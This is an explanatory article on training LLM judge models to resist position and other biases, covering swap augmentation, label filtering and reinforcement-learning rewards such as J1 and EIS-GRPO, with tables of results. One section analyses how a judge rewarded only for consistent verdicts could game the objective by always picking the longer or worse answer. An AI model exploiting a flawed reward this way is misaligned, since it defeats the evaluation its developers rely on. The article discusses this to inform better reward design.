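# Fine-tuning judge models against bias: swapped answer orders, reference answers and rubrics

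## What is a fine-tuned judge, and which biases is its training meant to remove?

A judge model is a language model that scores or compares the answers of other language models. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, check outputs in production and produce preference labels. A preference label records which of two answers to a question is better, and another model, called the policy, learns from these labels. Any general-purpose model can act as a judge if prompted to. A fine-tuned judge is a model, usually a small one, that developers have trained further on many examples of judgments.

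### Why train one, and how

In 2023 most automatic judging used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, through a paid API. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, objected that this exposes private data to an outside company, and that the company can change the model at any time, which makes earlier scores impossible to reproduce. A small judge run on one's own machines avoids both problems. It is also fast, which matters to anyone who needs hundreds of thousands of preference labels. Their smallest judge, with 7 billion parameters, compared 5,000 pairs of answers in three minutes on eight GPUs when it output scores without explanations.

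The cost argument for fine-tuned judges has become less clear-cut. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) list April 2026 prices of $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens for 21 general-purpose judges, so the saving depends heavily on which model one would otherwise use. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead attribute the popularity of fine-tuned judges to their better performance at smaller sizes and greater resistance to common biases than large prompted models.

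Making a judge starts with collecting questions and answers. For JudgeLM, Zhu and colleagues drew 105,000 tasks from public instruction datasets, gathered answers from 11 open models and paired them at random. A stronger model, called the teacher, then judges the pairs, and the judge learns to reproduce its verdicts. JudgeLM's teacher was GPT-4, which scored each answer from 1 to 10 and gave written reasons. The 100,000 judgments used for training cost about $4,000. Human raters can judge the pairs instead, and for some questions the right verdict is known in advance. Singh and colleagues paired one correct with one incorrect answer to maths and multiple-choice questions, so the teacher only had to supply explanations.

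In the last step, fine-tuning, Zhu and colleagues trained three sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model, to write out the teacher's scores and reasons. Other recipes show the judge good and bad judgments side by side, or reward it when its verdict is right. Weak models need some such training. Before it, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna failed to produce even a pair of scores on 77% of the test questions, while the trained judges failed on none. But a judge that imitates a teacher can also pick up the teacher's faults, and GPT-4 itself changed its verdict on about 14% of pairs when the order of the two answers was swapped.

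JudgeLM does pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers to the same question and decides which is better or calls a tie. In direct scoring, the judge sees a single answer and gives it a mark, for example from 1 to 5. Pairwise comparison is more common, and position bias is easiest to see there because the two answers can be swapped. Direct scoring has position bias too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the order in which a prompt lists its scoring criteria also changes the marks. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge in that test, ranked a different answer first in 21 to 38% of cases when a balanced set of orders replaced a fixed one.

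### The biases

**Position bias** is a tendency to prefer an answer because of its place in the prompt. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks for a list of four flowers to be categorized. One answer sorts them into shrubs, annuals and perennials, and the other just repeats the list. Their judge gave 8 points to whichever answer came first and 6 to the other, and wrote a plausible justification both times.

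**Knowledge bias** is their name for errors caused by the judge relying on missing or wrong pre-trained knowledge, so it is closer to ignorance than to a preference. In one example, the judge graded two answers that sorted technology firms into cloud-software and semiconductor companies. It gave 8 points to an answer that put Intel and AMD among the cloud-software firms. It gave 2 points to the other answer, which contained the same false sentence but classified most of the firms correctly.

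A judge has **format bias** when it performs well only under the prompt format used in training. A JudgeLM model trained on prompts without reference answers agreed with GPT-4 on 75.9% of answer pairs in that format. Agreement fell to 73.1% when the prompt also contained a reference answer, which should have made judging easier.

Judges can also favour fluent or long answers regardless of content. Researchers treated length as a major problem in 2023. Norman and colleagues now find almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges), but they tested only one pairwise prompt. A judge can still learn to prefer long answers from the labels in its fine-tuning dataset.

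A developer can correct a bias at three points. They can clean the labels, for instance by discarding every pair on which the verdict depends on the order of the answers. They can keep the labels and change the policy's training objective, say by subtracting a length penalty from its reward. Or they can retrain the judge, which is the subject here, so that it produces fewer biased labels.

### Measuring them

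Agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict matches that of the teacher or of human raters. It can be measured with the answers in only one order, so it can miss verdicts that would change if the answers were swapped. It also counts matches that happen by chance. In Norman and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human raters on 85% of pairs, but its Cohen's kappa was only 0.51, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of that gap may come from ties, which the 85% figure excludes.

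The other measures require the judge to see each pair of answers in both orders. Consistency is the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same. A pair counts as bias toward first if an answer does better in first place than in second, and as bias toward second if it does worse. A change from a win to a tie counts, as does a full reversal. Delta bias is the absolute difference between the share of pairs biased toward first and the share biased toward second. Consistent accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders.

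Here are ten invented pairs. The middle columns name the answer that wins, wherever it stands.

| Pair | Correct verdict | Verdict, A first | Verdict, B first | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | none |
| 2 | B | B | B | none |
| 3 | A | A | A | none |
| 4 | tie | tie | tie | none |
| 5 | A | B | B | none |
| 6 | A | A | B | toward first |
| 7 | B | tie | B | toward first |
| 8 | A | A | tie | toward first |
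| 9 | A | tie | A | toward second |
| 10 | B | B | A | toward second |

Five of the ten verdicts stay the same after the swap, so consistency is 50%. Bias toward first is 30% and bias toward second is 20%, so delta bias is 10 points. Consistency and the two biases always add up to 100% because each combination of verdicts counts toward exactly one of them. With three possible verdicts in each order, there are nine combinations, of which three are consistent, three favour the first position and three favour the second.

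In this example, agreement is 70% if the evaluator checks only the order with A first (pairs 1 to 4, 6, 8 and 10) and 60% for the order with B first. Consistent accuracy is 40%. It is lower than consistency because the judge picks the same wrong answer for pair 5 in both orders.

Delta bias is the easiest of these numbers to misread, because shifts in opposite directions cancel. When Zhu and colleagues had their 7-billion-parameter judge write an explanation before giving scores, delta bias fell from 13.1 points to 4.5, but consistency rose only from 73.5% to 74.4%. The judge flipped its verdicts almost as often as before, but the flips were more evenly split between the two directions.

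*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that when a judge flips, naming opposite winners in the two answer orders, exactly one verdict is right, provided the pair has a right answer. Without ties, accuracy averaged over both orders therefore equals consistent accuracy (the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders) plus half the share of flipped pairs. A judge that flips on 30% of pairs does no better than chance on those pairs, even if its overall accuracy is high.

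### Position bias in untrained judges

A benchmark by @LechMazur (2026) had general-purpose models compare two stories in both orders. Among pairs for which a model named a winner both times, the median model flipped, choosing a different story when the order changed, on 45%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, flipped on 66%. On average, the models picked the story shown first 63% of the time. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 20%, but it named a winner both times on only 55% of the pairs.

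The two stories in each pair are lightly edited versions of one story, so they are nearly equal in quality, and a judge that guessed at random would flip on half of the pairs. The median flip rate of 45% therefore mostly indicates that the models could not consistently tell the stories apart. Random guessing alone would not produce the 66% rate, which requires a bias toward one position.

Position bias looks milder on more ordinary material. Norman and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers to open-ended questions with human verdicts, and measured how far the first answer's chance of winning departs from one half. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002, GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, scored 0.192. Ties aside, this measure is half the delta bias, so here too a judge can score near zero and still often change its verdict when the answers are swapped. A judge can also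 be repeatable and still biased. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash returned nearly the same verdicts whenever the researchers reran the same prompts, yet both had a strong position bias.

Small models, the kind that people usually fine-tune into judges, can be very sensitive to answer order before that training. On a sample of 1,120 answer pairs, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that swapping the order changed Llama3-8B-Instruct's verdict on 76.2% of pairs and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's on 44.4%, compared with 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

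The direction of the bias can also vary within a single model. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned only slightly in Norman and colleagues' test, at 0.041. When it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), the order affected its verdict on 908 pairs. It chose the second summary both times on 794 of those pairs and the first both times on one. So a correction that pushes a judge away from the first answer would help in some settings and do harm in others.

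*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), the broadest study of what drives these differences, collected more than 150,000 judgments from 15 models. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept their verdict on 82% of pairs when the answers were swapped, and Claude 3 Haiku on 57%. Consistency depended on the judge, the task and the gap in quality between the answers, but hardly at all on the length of the prompt. The closer the two answers were in quality, the more often the verdict depended on their order.

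I would expect that result to hold, as the phrase goes, but part of it is built into the measure.

Shi and colleagues estimate the gap from the judges' own verdicts. They calculate how often one model's answers beat a baseline's, counting every flipped pair as a tie, and then measure how far that win rate is from 50%. Flips therefore pull the estimated gap toward zero. The estimate can't exceed half the consistency, so if a judge keeps its verdict on 60% of a model's pairs, the estimated gap can't be above 0.30, even if one model's answers are far better. Other evidence still suggests that the relationship is real. Shi and colleagues cite work from 2023 that found more conflicting verdicts when two answers had closer scores, and flip rates were very high for Mazur's near-identical stories.

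### Judging twice instead of training

Without training the judge, an evaluator can stop a preference for one position from deciding the winner. The evaluator runs the judge on both answer orders, keeps the verdict if it is the same each time, and otherwise calls the pair a tie. This works with any model, including one whose weights are unavailable.

Judging each pair in both answer orders doubles the cost, since labelling 100,000 pairs takes 200,000 calls. A single call doesn't show which verdicts would flip if the answers were swapped. *Will the Judge Flip?* describes an attempt to predict flips from a model's internal activations during the first call, which requires access to those activations.

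The larger problem is that the rule discards useful labels. In the ten pairs above, it turns pairs 6 to 10 into ties, although each has a better answer. The evaluator is left with four correct verdicts, one wrong one and five ties. If flips occur mostly between answers of similar quality, the rule removes the labels that would most help improve an already good policy, since its answers to a given question will often be close in quality. Shi and colleagues accept the rule as useful in practice but note that it does not reduce the judge's underlying sensitivity to order.

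Judging each pair in both orders doesn't catch errors that don't depend on order. The judge that gets pair 5 wrong gets it wrong both times, so its mistake passes the rule. The same happens when a judge lacks a fact or favors long answers, because swapping the answers doesn't supply the fact or change their length. Zhu and colleagues dismiss judging twice as a compromise for these reasons of time and reliability, and instead train the judge on pairs in both orders.

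## How does training on order-swapped examples reduce position bias?

Swap augmentation adds a copy of each training pair with the two answers in reverse order and the teacher's verdict adjusted to match. The judge therefore trains on each answer in both positions, with the same outcome each time. The aim is a judge whose verdict does not depend on answer order, so it needs only one run per pair.

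Avoiding the need to judge twice would save time and keep correct verdicts that judging twice discards. *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026) found that judging twice lowered every tested model's accuracy by 4 to 13 percentage points on LLMBar, an adversarial benchmark in which one answer is unambiguously better.

### How Zhu and colleagues trained JudgeLM

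Training on order-swapped examples is easiest to study in JudgeLM, because Zhu and colleagues published results with and without the swapping. They filtered out questions with wrong, irrelevant or harmful reference answers, then sampled 105,000 of the rest, using 100,000 for training and 5,000 for validation. Each pair of answers was drawn from the models' answers and the reference answer, and GPT-4 judged it twice, once with the reference answer provided and once without.

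The validation questions come from the same 19 categories as the training questions, including writing, law, maths and coding, but no question appears in both sets. The results below therefore cover answer pairs for new questions in categories the judge saw during training. The researchers also labelled the validation pairs before looking at GPT-4's verdicts, so that they could check those verdicts. The agreement figures still use GPT-4's verdicts as the correct answers.

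The prompt asks for the two scores first and then the explanation. The higher score wins, and equal scores make a tie. An evaluator can stop the judge after the scores, which cuts the smallest judge's run from 50 minutes to three. However, because the explanation comes after the scores, it can't influence them. The prompt also tells the judge not to let the order of the answers affect its judgment, but this instruction has little effect. After training on 3,500 samples without swapping, the smallest judge still changed its verdict on more than a quarter of the pairs when the answer order was reversed.

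Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, going through the data three times in batches of 128. With 100,000 samples, that is about 2,300 weight updates. Their tests of individual techniques used only 3,500 samples, or about 82 updates at the same settings, so they show how each technique affects a lightly trained judge.

Here is one of their training samples, with the explanations shortened.

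| | Original | Swapped copy |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Create an acronym from the letters ABCDEF | The same |
| Answer 1 | FIDE | A Better Comprehension of Digital Education Fund |
| Answer 2 | A Better Comprehension of Digital Education Fund | FIDE |
| Score for answer 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Score for answer 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Explanation | Assistant 1 used the wrong letters, Assistant 2 used all the right ones | Assistant 2 used the wrong letters, Assistant 1 used all the right ones |

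A short script can produce the swapped copy by exchanging the answers, the scores and the numbers in the explanation. This needs no extra calls to the teacher model, GPT-4, but it also means that GPT-4 never judges the reversed order. Given how often GPT-4 changes its verdict after a swap, about one copy in seven probably has a label that GPT-4 would not have given.

### Why mirrored data favours a judge that ignores order

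Consider all the pairs in which one answer is slightly better than the other, and suppose the judge can't distinguish these pairs any further. Let *p* be the probability that the judge gives to the better answer winning when it stands first, and *r* the same probability when it stands second. Fine-tuning minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the recorded verdicts. Leaving ties aside, if a fraction *f* of those verdicts favours the better answer, the average loss on a pair and its swapped copy is

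−[*f* log *p* + (1 − *f*) log(1 − *p*)] − [*f* log *r* + (1 − *f*) log(1 − *r*)]

Every verdict occurs once in each order, so the same *f* appears in both halves. The loss is lowest when each probability equals *f*, so the best-fitting judge has *p* = *r* = *f* and treats the two orders alike. Without the swapped copies, the fraction can differ between the orders, and the judge learns that difference.

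For example, a hypothetical teacher labels answer pairs presented in random order, and picks the better answer 90% of the time when it comes first and 70% of the time when it comes second. A judge that fits these labels well learns the same two rates. In the mirrored data, half of the samples with the better answer first are originals, whose labels are right 90% of the time. The other half are swapped copies of samples where the better answer came second, whose labels are right 70% of the time. The labels for this order are therefore right 80% of the time on average, and the same calculation gives 80% when the better answer comes second.

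Mirroring doesn't correct any labels, so a fifth of them are still wrong. But the errors no longer depend on position, so the teacher's position bias has become label noise.

For a judge that outputs its most probable verdict, 90%, 70% and 80% all lead to the better answer, so mirroring wouldn't change any verdicts in this example. It can change them for closer pairs. Suppose the teacher picks the better answer 70% of the time when it is first and 40% when it is second. A judge trained on the original data changes its verdict with the order, while a judge trained on mirrored data learns 55% and picks the better answer both times. But if the teacher's rates are 60% and 30%, the mirrored judge learns 45% and picks the worse answer both times. Because better consistency doesn't always bring better accuracy, developers should choose a teacher with little position bias if possible. Recent models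 differ widely in this bias. In the summary comparisons in *BayesJudge*, order affected the verdict of DeepSeek V4 Flash on 142 pairs, against 908 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The argument covers only the pairs in the training set. A judge could memorize every training verdict in both orders and still choose whichever answer comes first on a new pair. Its training loss would be as low as that of a judge that relied on content. This is less likely in practice because position alone can't predict the verdicts in a mirrored set, while the content of the answers can. Training on 100,000 such pairs therefore tends to favor the use of content, but how far this carries over to new pairs has to be tested.

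The JudgeLM models' position bias also differed from GPT-4's. GPT-4 slightly favored the second answer, with 8.1% of pairs shifting toward it and 6.1% toward the first. Every JudgeLM model trained without the special techniques favored the first answer, the smallest model by 13 points. So swap augmentation mostly had to correct a bias that came from somewhere other than GPT-4, perhaps from the base model or from having to write the scores first.

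### What the ablation measured

Zhu and colleagues tested swap augmentation with an ablation, a comparison that changes only one component. The table below compares their result with those of two other 7-billion-parameter judges from the same paper. All figures come from the validation set without references and are percentages, except delta bias, which is in percentage points.

| Training | Agreement with GPT-4 | Consistency | Bias toward first | Bias toward second | Delta bias |
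|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 samples | 75.87 | 73.45 | 19.83 | 6.72 | 13.11 |
| 3,500 samples, swap augmentation | 76.51 | 78.89 | 15.34 | 5.77 | 9.57 |
| 3,500 samples, reasons before scores | 75.54 | 74.39 | 15.05 | 10.56 | 4.50 |
| 10,000 samples, no swapping | 78.89 | 78.25 | 17.30 | 4.45 | 12.85 |

Swap augmentation raised consistency by 5.4 points. With 5,000 test pairs, each figure has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so chance in the choice of pairs can't explain a gain that large. Agreement rose by only 0.6 points, which is too small to draw a conclusion from. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the test with LLaMA-7B as the base model, with consistency rising from 69.6% to 73.5% and agreement from 71.3% to 72.4%.

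After swap augmentation, the judge was less sensitive to order, but most of its remaining shifts still favoured the first answer (about 73%, compared with about 75% before). Shifts toward the first answer fell by 23% and shifts toward the second fell by 14%. The judge seems to have got somewhat better at telling the answers apart, so any remaining preference for a position affects its verdict less often. If the training had simply pushed the judge away from the first position, shifts toward the second should have become more common.

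Training on more data also improves consistency. The judge trained on 10,000 samples without swapping reached 78.3% consistency, nearly the same as the judge with swap augmentation, and agreed with GPT-4 more often than any other judge in the table. If swap augmentation doubled the 3,500 samples to 7,000, some of its benefit could come from the extra training. A straight line between the results for 3,500 and 10,000 samples, with the number of samples on a logarithmic scale, gives about 76.6% consistency for 7,000 unswapped samples. Roughly, then, up to three of the 5.4 points could come from the larger number of samples. The real share is probably smaller, since a swapped copy contains no new question or answer.

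Some evidence suggests an effect specific to swapping. In the judge trained on 10,000 samples, 80% of the shifts favoured the first answer, so the extra data made it more consistent but did not reduce its lean towards the first answer. Its delta bias was 12.9 points, compared with 9.6 for the judge with swap augmentation. The comparison lacks a control judge trained twice on the same 3,500 samples in their original order, which would separate the effect of symmetry from that of additional updates.

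The training set may not have grown. The paper describes swapping as a way to generate new samples, but the training command in the code that Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) released sets a swap ratio of 0.5. One natural reading is that the program reverses each sample with probability one half instead of adding a copy. The judge would then train on the same number of samples as before, and the objection about extra data would mostly no longer apply. On average, the labels would still be equally accurate in both orders, as in the 80% example above, though a given pair might appear in only one order. The ablation may also have used a different setting from the published command.

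Writing the reasons before the scores mostly evens out the shifts instead of preventing them, which suggests that writing scores first contributes to the lean toward the first answer. Zhu and colleagues kept the scores first because it is faster and because explaining first did not improve agreement. They did not report a judge that combined swap augmentation with explanations first, although the two seem to act on different parts of the problem.

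### Size, data and the full method

Swap augmentation improves consistency less than using a larger judge does. The 33-billion-parameter judge, trained on 3,500 samples without swapping, gave the same verdict in both answer orders on 85.2% of pairs. The smallest judge reached 78.9% when trained on the same samples with swap augmentation, and 82.6% when trained on all 100,000 samples.

Larger models and more training data reduced position bias almost entirely by reducing bias toward the first answer. Across the twelve combinations of model size and training set that Zhu and colleagues tried, bias toward the first answer fell from 19.8% to 6.9%, while bias toward the second stayed between 4.5% and 6.7%. The largest judge trained on the most data was nearly balanced, with a delta bias of 1.6 points, even without order-swapped training examples. Its consistency was 87.9%, compared with 85.8%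 for its teacher, GPT-4. A student can be more consistent than its teacher because many of the teacher's order-dependent verdicts follow no pattern that a student could learn.

The judges that Zhu and colleagues released use all three of their techniques: swap augmentation and the two methods for handling reference answers. The paper reports these judges separately from the plain judges trained on 100,000 samples and does not present them as a controlled comparison, but both sets of results use the same validation questions without references.

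| Judge size | Agreement, plain | Agreement, full method | Consistency, plain | Consistency, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 83.71 | 81.11 | 82.62 | 83.57 |
| 13 billion | 85.87 | 84.33 | 83.01 | 85.01 |
| 33 billion | 90.06 | 89.03 | 87.93 | 91.36 |

At every model size, the full method has higher consistency but lower agreement with GPT-4. This looks like a bad trade for the smallest judge, which gained one point of consistency and lost 2.6 points of agreement. The trade looks better for the largest judge, which gained 3.4 points of consistency and lost one point of agreement. The largest judge's delta bias rose from 1.63 to 2.46 points even though shifts in both directions became rarer, because shifts toward the second answer fell more than shifts toward the first.

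Agreement may have fallen because of the mix of training formats rather than swap augmentation. The full method mixes samples with and without references, so the judge probably had fewer samples in the format of this test. At each size, its agreement is within 0.4 points of that of a plain judge trained on 30,000 samples, which fits this explanation. However, neither swapping nor mixing formats lowered agreement in the small tests with 3,500 samples. Only a full-scale run with swap augmentation alone could settle the question.

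We should also expect a judge that ignores order to lose some agreement with GPT-4. When GPT-4 changes its verdict after a swap, a perfectly consistent judge can match it in at most one of the two orders. GPT-4 does this on 14.2% of validation pairs, so the consistent judge's agreement, averaged over both orders, can't exceed about 92.9%. The largest plain judge, at 90.1% in one order, is already close to that limit. Past this point, a judge can gain agreement by reproducing GPT-4's sensitivity to order, which the training is supposed to remove.

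Human labels would show whether the lost agreement matters. The 33-billion-parameter JudgeLM matched one human annotator's verdicts on 90.7% of pairs, compared with 84.5% for GPT-4 and 79.8% for a second annotator. That is encouraging, but without the same figure for the plain judge, it doesn't show whether the techniques helped.

### Swapping, filtering and balancing

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) handled order differently when preparing the training data for *PandaLM*, a judge that predates JudgeLM by a few months. They had GPT-3.5 judge pairs in both orders and removed every sample on which the two verdicts conflicted, which left 300,000 samples for training a LLaMA model.

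Filtering, which keeps only the pairs on which the teacher gives the same verdict in both orders, produces cleaner labels than swapping. With the invented teacher that is right 90% of the time in one order and 70% in the other, 80% of the labels in swapped data are right. After filtering, at least 87.5% are right, and the exact figure depends on how often the teacher's errors in the two orders fall on the same pairs. But filtering requires two teacher calls per pair and discards 20 to 40% of the pairs. These are probably the closest pairs, from which a judge has the most to learn.

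Filtering the training data also doesn't stop the student from having a position bias of its own. On JudgeLM's validation set, PandaLM's 7-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict on 74.8% of pairs when the answers were swapped. LLaMA-7B trained on only 3,500 JudgeLM samples with swap augmentation reached 73.5%. PandaLM was at a disadvantage because the questions were unfamiliar, but the comparison gives no reason to think that filtering is enough. Wang and colleagues still ran their trained judge in both orders when they compared models, and counted conflicting verdicts as ties.

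*J4R* (2025), a paper on training judges with reinforcement learning, describes two more recent approaches. Some developers include both orders of each pair as separate training samples, which doubles the size of the training set. Others only balance the set so that neither position wins more often overall, which avoids the extra training time. *J4R* credits the doubling approach to a 2023 work by Li and colleagues, apparently Auto-J, a judge with 13 billion parameters. Auto-J had the highest consistency of the outside judges that Zhu and colleagues tested, 84.3%, but agreed with GPT-4 on only 74.9% of pairs. It differs from PandaLM in size and base model as well as training data, so its consistency can't be attributed to swapping alone.

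Balancing how often each position wins is a weaker condition than swapping. A balanced set stops the judge from learning that the first answer usually wins, but it can still contain a position bias that depends on the kind of pair. For example, the first answer could win too often on maths questions and the second too often on writing, even though each position wins equally often overall.

Balancing also doesn't fully remove a teacher's bias. The invented teacher picks the first answer in 60% of the original samples. A developer can even out the wins by randomly discarding a third of the samples in which the first answer won. The remaining labels are right in 86% of samples with the better answer first and 78% of those with the better answer second. This narrows the gap from 20 points to 8, whereas swapping closes it. If the right verdict is known in advance, as it is for many maths problems,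 the labels have no position bias to remove, and randomizing the order is a reasonable shortcut. Prometheus 2, a later open judge, also relied on balanced data.

Later evidence on swapping is mixed. *OffsetBias* (2024), which describes training data meant to make judges resistant to several biases, includes an ablation of swap augmentation. Swapping raised accuracy on every benchmark tested but did not significantly improve the judge's consistency across the two answer orders. This is nearly the opposite of JudgeLM's ablation, where consistency rose but agreement with the teacher barely changed.

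One possible explanation is that the *OffsetBias* judge had little order sensitivity left to remove and benefited mainly from the additional training samples. JudgeLM's smallest judge was still very sensitive to order after about 82 updates. This explanation would also fit JudgeLM's scaling results, in which larger and better-trained judges showed less position bias even without swapping. But it remains a guess, because the two projects used different data and tests. JudgeLM's result is more relevant to a developer starting with a small model and a few thousand samples, and swapping is easy enough to try. The developer would still need to test the finished judge in both orders, since the judge in JudgeLM's ablation changed its verdict on 21% of pairs even with swap augmentation.

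## Can the training objective itself demand the same verdict in both orders?

In swap augmentation, the loss treats the two orders of a pair as unrelated examples, so it never compares the judge's two verdicts. Since 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning, which can score the two orders together.

*J4R* gives a reason to train judges to reach the same verdict in both orders. Across 11 judges, consistency was much lower on JudgeBench, a set of 350 hard pairs on knowledge, maths, reasoning and code, than on three easier benchmarks. Judges that other groups had already trained with reinforcement learning had the same problem.

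### Rewarding verdicts that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own judgments instead of copying a teacher's, and a program rewards those that reach the right verdict. The developer therefore needs pairs of answers where the better one is known, but doesn't need a teacher to explain the verdicts.

The usual algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. For each prompt, the judge samples a group of judgments, each with an explanation and a verdict. A right verdict typically earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each judgment:

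*A* = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes judgments with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits the size of each update and penalizes the judge for drifting far from its starting point.

Suppose a judge leans toward the first answer. It samples 16 judgments of a pair with the better answer first, and 12 are right. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right judgment has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. With the better answer second, only 4 of 16 are right, so each right judgment gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The rarer outcome always gets the larger weight. If all 16 judgments get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that prompt.

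*FairJudge* (2026) still uses this GRPO formula to train a debiased judge, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) applies GRPO to pairs altered to contain known biases. But if each order forms its own group, plain GRPO, like swap augmentation, does not directly reward the judge for giving the same verdict in both orders.

### Why consistency can't be the only goal

An obvious fix is to reward the judge for giving the same verdict in both orders. The table shows the reward a judge would get for different habits under three rules. The first three rows assume that the judge can't tell which answer is better.

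| Habit | 1 for each right verdict (average) | 1 only if both verdicts are right | 1 if the verdicts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses afresh each time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always picks the longer answer, which is better half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always picks the worse answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always picks the better answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the objective rewards only agreement between the two orders, any rule that ignores order earns the full reward, even one that always picks the worse answer. One such rule, picking the longer answer, is much easier to learn than judging quality. Any usable objective must therefore also reward correct verdicts.

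The ordinary reward of 1 for each right verdict does nothing to reduce position bias on pairs that the judge can't tell apart, because always picking the first answer earns as much as any other guess. This may be part of why judges stay inconsistent on hard questions.

Rewarding a judge only when it is right in both orders does push it toward giving the same verdict. But a judge that changes its verdict when the answers are swapped then gets no reward, just as if it had been wrong both times. A judge that can't tell which answer is better therefore does best by guessing from something other than position, so that it picks the same answer in both orders. About half of those guesses will be wrong, so we should expect some of the extra consistency to come from making the same mistake twice.

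### J1: rewarding a pair only when both verdicts are right

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta tested this rule in *J1* (2025). They trained judges on 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers, 17,000 for user requests to chatbots and 5,000 for maths problems. The worse answer in each pair was a model's response to a distorted version of the user's request or, for maths, a solution with the wrong result.

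Both orders of each pair go into the same training batch. In the basic version, a judgment gets a reward of 1 if its verdict is right. In the version with a consistency reward, it gets 1 only if the verdicts in both orders are right. The judge samples five judgments per prompt, but the paper doesn't explain how judgments from one order are matched with those from the other.

The table compares 8-billion-parameter judges, all starting from the same Llama model, on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies and count an unreadable verdict as wrong. All figures are percentages.

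| Training | Accuracy, average of both orders | Right in both orders | Wrong in both | Right in only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 30.2 | 21.4 | 48.4 |
| GRPO, one random order per pair | 58.0 | 38.3 | 22.4 | 39.3 |
| GRPO, both orders | 58.8 | 39.1 | 21.5 | 39.4 |
| GRPO, both orders, consistency reward | 58.3 | 43.9 | 27.3 | 28.8 |
| EvalPlanner (DPO) | 52.7 | 37.3 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

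The third and fourth rows differ only in the reward, so comparing them isolates the effect of the consistency reward. It cut the share of pairs that the judge got right in only one order by 10.6 points. Of these, 4.8 points became right in both orders and 5.8 became wrong in both. This is close to the even split expected if the judge guessed on these pairs and kept the same guess in both orders. Average accuracy fell slightly.

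Suppose an evaluator collects preference labels by running the judge in both orders and keeping only the pairs with matching verdicts. With the consistency reward, they would keep about 71% of pairs instead of 61%, but 38% of the kept labels would be wrong instead of 35%.

The results on JudgeBench are somewhat better. The share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 42.0% to 45.4%, while the share judged incorrectly in both rose by only one percentage point. With 350 pairs, however, differences this small could be due to chance.

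Adding the second order alone had little effect on PPE Correctness, but it raised consistent accuracy on JudgeBench from 36.6% to 42.0%. The evidence for swapping is therefore as mixed here as in the earlier supervised work.

These tests use data unlike the training set. The training pairs are synthetic, while the test pairs contain other models' ordinary answers, mostly to new kinds of questions. However, PPE Correctness includes some maths problems from the same source as the training data.

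EvalPlanner, in the last row, trained on the same pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which collects good and bad judgments in advance and trains the judge to prefer the good ones. The resulting judge was right in only one order much less often than the untrained model, and its consistency was among the best in the table. But it was wrong in both orders on nearly a third of pairs, and its average accuracy was below the untrained model's.

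Whitehouse and colleagues trained their main judges, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters, on both orders with the ordinary reward instead of the consistency reward. The 70-billion-parameter judge was right in both orders on 61.2% of PPE Correctness pairs, so size mattered far more than the consistency reward.

They also trained direct-scoring judges on the same pairs, rewarding them when the better answer got the higher score. The order of the answers can't affect such a judge, but the judge can give both answers the same score. The 8-billion-parameter version was right on 53.8% of PPE Correctness pairs and tied on 9.4%.

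That is much higher than the 43.9% for the best pairwise judge of that size, but the pairwise judge has to be right in both answer orders. Random guessing would score 25% under that rule, while a scoring judge that guessed at random and never tied would get 50%. When the pairwise judge has to be right only once, it reaches 58.3%.

### Equivalent Initial State GRPO: comparing judgments across orders

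J1 changes the reward, while *J4R* keeps a separate reward for each verdict and changes what the algorithm compares that reward with. Its method, Equivalent Initial State GRPO (EIS-GRPO), appeared in 2025, and the ACL conference published the paper in July 2026.

The "initial state" is the prompt. Two prompts are equivalent if they contain the same relevant information, for example if they differ only in the wording of an instruction or the order of multiple-choice options. For a judge, two prompts that show the same pair of answers in opposite orders are equivalent. Swapping the order changes the correct label from A to B, but the label still refers to the same answer.

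Training on a pair then works as follows:

1. The judge samples 16 judgments in each order, 32 in total.
2. Each judgment earns 1 for the right verdict, plus 0.5 for correct formatting or minus 0.5 for incorrect formatting.
3. The algorithm calculates a local advantage by comparing each reward with the 16 from the same order, as in plain GRPO.
4. It calculates a joint advantage by comparing the reward with all 32.
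5. It adds the two advantages and updates the judge, using the order in which it wrote that judgment.

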